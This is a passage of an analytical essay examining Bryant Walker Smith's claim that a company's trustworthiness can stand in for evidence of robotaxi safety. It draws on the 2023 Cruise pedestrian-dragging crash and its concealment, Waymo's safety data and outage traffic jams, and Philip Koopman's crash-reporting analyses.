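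The camera example still supports Smith's argument. Anyone can walk around a parked robotaxi and count at least some of its cameras, and the Quinn report, released with the analysis, mentions a "9 camera view". That may not be the number Cruise removed, but it suggests that keeping the number secret protected little. Redactions like this also make it harder for a company to show why the public can believe its account, and Smith's definition includes showing this.

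Smith went too far in treating the redactions as proof of bad character. He wrote that hiding more was "an especially bad look" under the circumstances, but a bad look is a matter of perception, which he had just asked his readers to keep separate from conduct. It is more useful to ask whether the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the company's explanation of the crash. Redacting the number of cameras probably doesn't, though redacting some of the paragraphs and figures might.

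### The confidential settlement

In his 2026 answers to senators, Smith wrote that Cruise settled with the injured woman, "but the terms were kept from the public". He did not say who wanted them kept secret. In his testimony earlier that month, he had said that companies betray trust when they buy victims' silence and mislead the public by doing so. He was speaking of companies in general, so applying this remark to Cruise is an inference. His list of breaches of trust also includes forced confidential settlements.

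Smith cares about lawsuits because they bring out facts that companies would rather keep private. His example is a 2019 crash in which a driver relying on Tesla's driver-assistance system ran a stop sign and hit two people, killing one. Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key data about the crash, and acknowledged having the data only after an independent expert recovered them from the vehicle. A jury later awarded $200 million in punitive damages. A trial over the Cruise crash might likewise have brought out what GM knew during October 2023, a question Quinn Emanuel left largely unanswered.

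But Smith did not discuss the woman's own interests. She may not have wanted strangers to know about her injuries or her money. She may have asked for confidentiality herself, or accepted it in return for a larger payment. A trial could have meant years of waiting and hostile questions about why she had crossed against the signal. She had no duty to go through that so the public could learn more about Cruise. The secrecy also kept less from the public than it might have in another case, because two investigations had already described the crash in detail.

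A settlement can protect a victim's privacy by keeping the payment and her medical history confidential, while leaving her free to talk about the crash and share evidence with regulators. Smith's objection has much less force against such an agreement. Cruise's reported $8 million settlement suggests that the company took its obligation to the victim of the 2023 crash seriously, but because the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the money covers her losses or whether she is free to speak.

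## Whether a company's trustworthiness can stand in for evidence of safety

Smith's interest in corporate honesty goes beyond fairness to victims and the public. In February 2026 Smith told the Senate Commerce Committee that the best proxy for the safety of automated vehicles is the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy them. A proxy is something people measure because they can't easily measure the thing they care about. Taken together, his testimony and his answers to senators make this argument:

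1. Companies drive automated vehicles. They act through machine agents (the automated driving system) and human agents (such as remote assistants). A vehicle is therefore "only as safe as the companies responsible for it".
2. It is hard to establish a system's safety in advance, because direct proof takes "literally millions of miles of real-world experience".
3. Regulators can assess a company's trustworthiness, which Smith equates here with its integrity, before anything goes wrong.
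4. Trustworthiness is therefore the best available proxy for safety.

Smith intends trustworthiness as a proxy for safety in decisions made before deployment. In a 2019 talk, he said that after a failure he would ask whether the system was at least as safe as a human in the same maneuver, at least as safe as a comparable system, and safer than the last system to fail. Before deployment, which he called the "tricky" part, there is no failure to examine, so he would look for "reasonable confidence that the developer is worthy of our trust".

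The Cruise crash is easy to judge by the first of Smith's tests for failures, since even Exponent accepted that an alert human would not have driven on after the impact. But nobody could apply that test without knowing about the dragging, which Cruise kept from the public for three weeks. Smith allows for this problem in his testimony, where he says that people can evaluate a vehicle after a crash only if the data are "available and credible". Judging a system after a failure therefore also depends partly on the company's honesty, which strengthens his case for caring about it.

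### The company as driver

The idea that a company drives its automated cars fits Cruise well. Smith and Wansley point out that every robotaxi in a company's fleet runs a copy of the same automated driving system, so in a sense they all have the same driver. The fault that led the car to drag the pedestrian was present in all 950 systems that Cruise recalled. People at the company also played a part, since remote staff connected to the car within seconds but Cruise had designed it to move without waiting for them.

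Under Smith's approach, people can hold a company responsible without first deciding whether a human or a machine was driving. This also matters for more recent crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* described two crashes in Austin, Texas, in which remote human operators appear to have been driving. In one, the operator sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence.

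It is harder to infer safety from responsibility. States license human drivers by testing whether they can see and drive, not by judging their integrity, and they take licenses away from people with bad records. If companies are drivers, regulators could reasonably ask them to take a driving test too. Smith's phrase "only as safe as" leaves room for such a test because it makes trustworthiness an upper limit on safety, and a trustworthy company may still build a bad system.

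### What miles on the road can prove

Smith is right that rare, severe crashes are hard to measure in advance. A test fleet might have driven ten million miles or more before the fault appeared once, based on Cruise's estimate of how often a collision like the one on 2 October could recur.

Deaths are rarer still. If fatal collisions occur at random at the US average of 1.33 per 100 million miles, the chance of driving *m* million miles without one is e^(−0.0133*m*), which falls to 5% at about 225 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive that far without a fatal collision before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was below average. Waymo had driven about 200 million miles by February 2026, and Smith and Wansley thought it was too early to draw conclusions about fatal crashes.

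For common crashes, by contrast, there is direct evidence. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of the company's driverless travel with human driving and found that Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Smith and Wansley note that Waymo reported the data itself and that the human benchmarks are open to dispute, but they "don't doubt the direction of the results" for routine driving. They also cite an earlier independent study in San Francisco by Jiayu Joyce Chen and Steven Shladover, which found 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 15.5 for Uber.

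For an established company, regulators now have some direct evidence of safety and can rely less on trustworthiness as a proxy. At the same Senate hearing, Waymo said that it earned trust through its "transparent and exceptional safety record". Smith uses a company's trustworthiness to predict its safety, whereas Waymo offers its safety record as a reason to trust it. But Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the comparison with human drivers was still open.

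A third option is for regulators to examine the engineering. They could ask what a Cruise robotaxi would do after hitting a person, and whether it would check underneath before moving, without waiting for ten million miles of driving.

### Were there warning signs?

Trustworthiness, Smith's proxy for safety, is useful only if regulators can spot an untrustworthy company early. In 2019 he told them to look for breaches such as hyperbolic claims and misrepresented evidence. But he doesn't identify any such breach by Cruise before the crash in his 2024 post or his 2026 answers to senators.

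Cruise's crash reporting is the best-documented candidate. In *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023), a post on his Safe Autonomy blog, Koopman compared the federal and California databases for driverless Cruise crashes in July and August 2023. He found 39 crashes in NHTSA's database, but only eight of them in the DMV's. Seven of the 31 missing from the DMV's database involved an actual or possible injury, including the collision with the fire truck, one with a pedestrian, and one in which a reversing robotaxi touched a cyclist.

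Koopman cautioned that Cruise may not have had to file the missing reports, because California required crash reports for testing but not for deployment. He could not tell how the company decided which crashes counted as testing, and thought it might be a management decision. He also noticed that Cruise had blacked out street names in its federal reports as confidential business information, although the same names appeared in its California reports.

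Cruise's reporting to California is weak evidence of dishonesty. Cruise had reported all 39 crashes to NHTSA, so it wasn't hiding them from government altogether, and it did not create the gap in California's rules. Koopman recommended that the DMV close the gap by requiring all companies to submit unredacted copies of every federal report. Still, a company that wanted to be candid about its failures could have sent the state those reports without being asked. Cruise's reporting suggests that it viewed its duties as narrowly as its communications chief later did with the press.

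The timing also limits what the comparison can show. Koopman made it on 28 October, four days after the suspension, when companies had had time to file their August reports. In September, an outsider might have found the databases incomplete simply because companies had not yet had time to file.

Other signs were easier to see before the crash. On 26 August a Cruise robotaxi travelling at 1.4 mph hit a pedestrian who had stepped off the curb, and an ambulance took the person away. Koopman complained in another Safe Autonomy post that Cruise blamed other people for its crashes as much as it could, while the public kept hearing that robotaxis were safer than human drivers. In his later paper, he wrote that the robotaxis' repeated interference with emergency crews was ample warning that Cruise had removed its safety drivers too soon.

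Most of these signs concerned the vehicles and the company's priorities, not its honesty. In August, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in response to a crash. Before October 2023, regulators had better evidence that Cruise's cars were causing trouble than that Cruise would conceal the truth, which counts against the argument that integrity is easier to judge in advance than safety.

### Honest companies and unsafe cars

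A company's honesty does not determine whether its automated driving system is safe. In the Cruise crash, much of what went wrong with the car had nothing to do with the cover-up. Koopman found that the robotaxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the paths the system predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for that possibility.

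Koopman drew engineering lessons from this. A company should not let its cars accelerate toward people, even if it is confident that they will move. It should treat a crash in the next lane as a danger to its own car, and find out where everyone is, including anyone under the car, before letting the car move again. He also warned developers against dismissing unlikely events as unreasonable. Cruise staff had called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track the pedestrian through such a collision.

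An entirely honest company could have made all these mistakes. Even if Cruise had told everyone on the morning of 3 October that its car had dragged the woman, its other robotaxis would still have had the same fault that day. Candor would have helped regulators respond sooner, but it wouldn't have prevented the dragging.

Smith could answer that, by his definition, a trustworthy company must be more than honest. It must market only what it reasonably believes to be safe and supervise its product throughout the product's life. This definition ties trustworthiness more closely to safety than one based only on integrity, but it also makes trustworthiness harder to assess. To judge whether a company's belief is reasonable, a regulator has to look at the engineering evidence that relying on trustworthiness was supposed to make less necessary.

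A better reply is that regulators depend on companies for most of the evidence about their systems, so they need some confidence in a company's honesty before they can use what it gives them. Honesty is then a condition for relying on the evidence and cannot replace it. This fits Smith's other proposals. In his spoken testimony, *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he asked for safety cases that are "clearly supported, robustly interrogated, and routinely updated". In the written version, he wanted federal agencies to hire people who could take a system apart and question its assumptions. He also told senators that NHTSA had roughly as many staff as an Amazon warehouse, which helps explain why he thinks regulators need a shortcut.

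Honesty and safety may also have common causes. Koopman found that Cruise's crisis team concentrated almost entirely on the media story and abandoned its response plan as "too manually intensive". He found no sign that anyone at Cruise called 911, though a bystander did. The remote contractors knew almost at once that the car had hit someone, but the first alert to employees described a minor collision. A company that handles bad news this badly is likely to miss safety problems as well as mislead people about them. But one case can't show how often honesty and safety go together, and Koopman's recommendations include steps that an honest company might also neglect, such as rehearsing its crisis plan and halting the fleet after a serious crash.

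### Can outsiders tell?

Outsiders, even suspicious experts, may also trust a company too much because it deceives them. On 21 October 2023, nearly three weeks after the crash, Koopman published an analysis on Safe Autonomy based on what Cruise had reported. He warned readers to assume that Cruise had described events in the way most favorable to itself. Even so, his account had the robotaxi running over the pedestrian and stopping, with no second movement. When the dragging became public, he supposed that Cruise had included it in the redacted part of its federal report, but Cruise had left it out.

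The proof of Cruise's concealment came mostly from internal messages that Quinn Emanuel published after the scandal. A regulator assessing Cruise's integrity in the summer of 2023 would not have had those messages. Looking for early breaches helps only when companies commit them in public.

*Can Corporations Be Trusted?* (Feldman, 2026) offers some support for assessing companies anyway. Feldman, a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University, notes that corporations deal with regulators repeatedly, care about their reputations and work through processes that others can monitor. They also can't complain that a regulator violates their personal autonomy by considering their past behavior. But concern for reputation can also discourage candor. It was one reason Cruise's leaders left the false impression in place on 3 October.

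Smith proposes checking what companies say. In his answers to senators, he cited Cruise to argue that safety data must be "available and verifiable" and must include failures as well as successes. He also cited Tesla, which had long denied having key data about a fatal 2019 crash. Smith added that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers and so had not agreed to arbitration.

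Tesla's system required a human driver, and the company's dispute was with crash victims in court, while Cruise's was with regulators and the public within days of the crash. Despite these important differences, the truth came out in both cases because someone outside the company had another source. The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency, and the independent expert in the Tesla case had the car's memory. This supports Smith's demand for verifiable data more strongly than his claim that people can judge a company's integrity in advance.

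### Learning from another company's crash

In 2026 Smith also cited the cat and dog that Waymo's robotaxis had killed as a sign that other companies had not learned from Cruise to check under their vehicles, and he warned that the next victims could be children. The deaths don't prove that Waymo ignored the Cruise crash, because a system that can detect an adult might still miss a much smaller cat. But Smith's worry follows from his 2019 standard that each system should be safer than the last one to fail.

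Waymo's traffic jams during the December 2025 power outage raised a similar problem. About a year earlier, a federal advisory committee that Smith vice-chaired had warned that automated vehicles might stop in dangerous places if an outage disabled traffic signals and slowed communications with remote staff. Waymo had planned for the failure of individual signals but not for a wider outage. Its cars drove through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first, which created a backlog.

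Smith at first criticized Waymo's candor more harshly than he did in his answers to the Senate. Soon after the outage, he wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company should be "much more forthcoming" about the jams, the dead pets and its robotaxis' failures to stop for school buses. Waymo published its explanation of the jams two days later, and in February Smith credited the company for doing so.

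The jams and the Cruise crash also show why learning from a failure can be difficult. Cruise's robotaxi moved when it should have stayed put, and Koopman suggested that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because people had criticized its robotaxis for blocking traffic. His remedy was to wait for remote staff after a collision, but Waymo's robotaxis caused the jams by waiting for remote staff when they should have kept going. The two lessons are compatible, since collisions are rare and dark signals during an outage are not, but a company that applied only one could make the other problem worse.

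A company can therefore be candid without learning from its failures, or learn from them without being candid. Waymo explained its jams publicly but had not acted on a year-old warning. Cruise misled the public about the dragging but then wrote a software update to prevent it from happening again. Smith wants companies to explain what they have learned "more broadly" from a failure, but the three-part definition in Law of the Newly Possible doesn't expressly include learning from others' failures.

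His later work has not filled that gap. The Georgetown article remains unpublished, and *Publications*, Smith's own list of his works, includes no blog post about Cruise after January 2024. Regulators could fill the gap by asking every robotaxi company, after a crash like Cruise's, what its own vehicles would have done and what evidence supports its answer.
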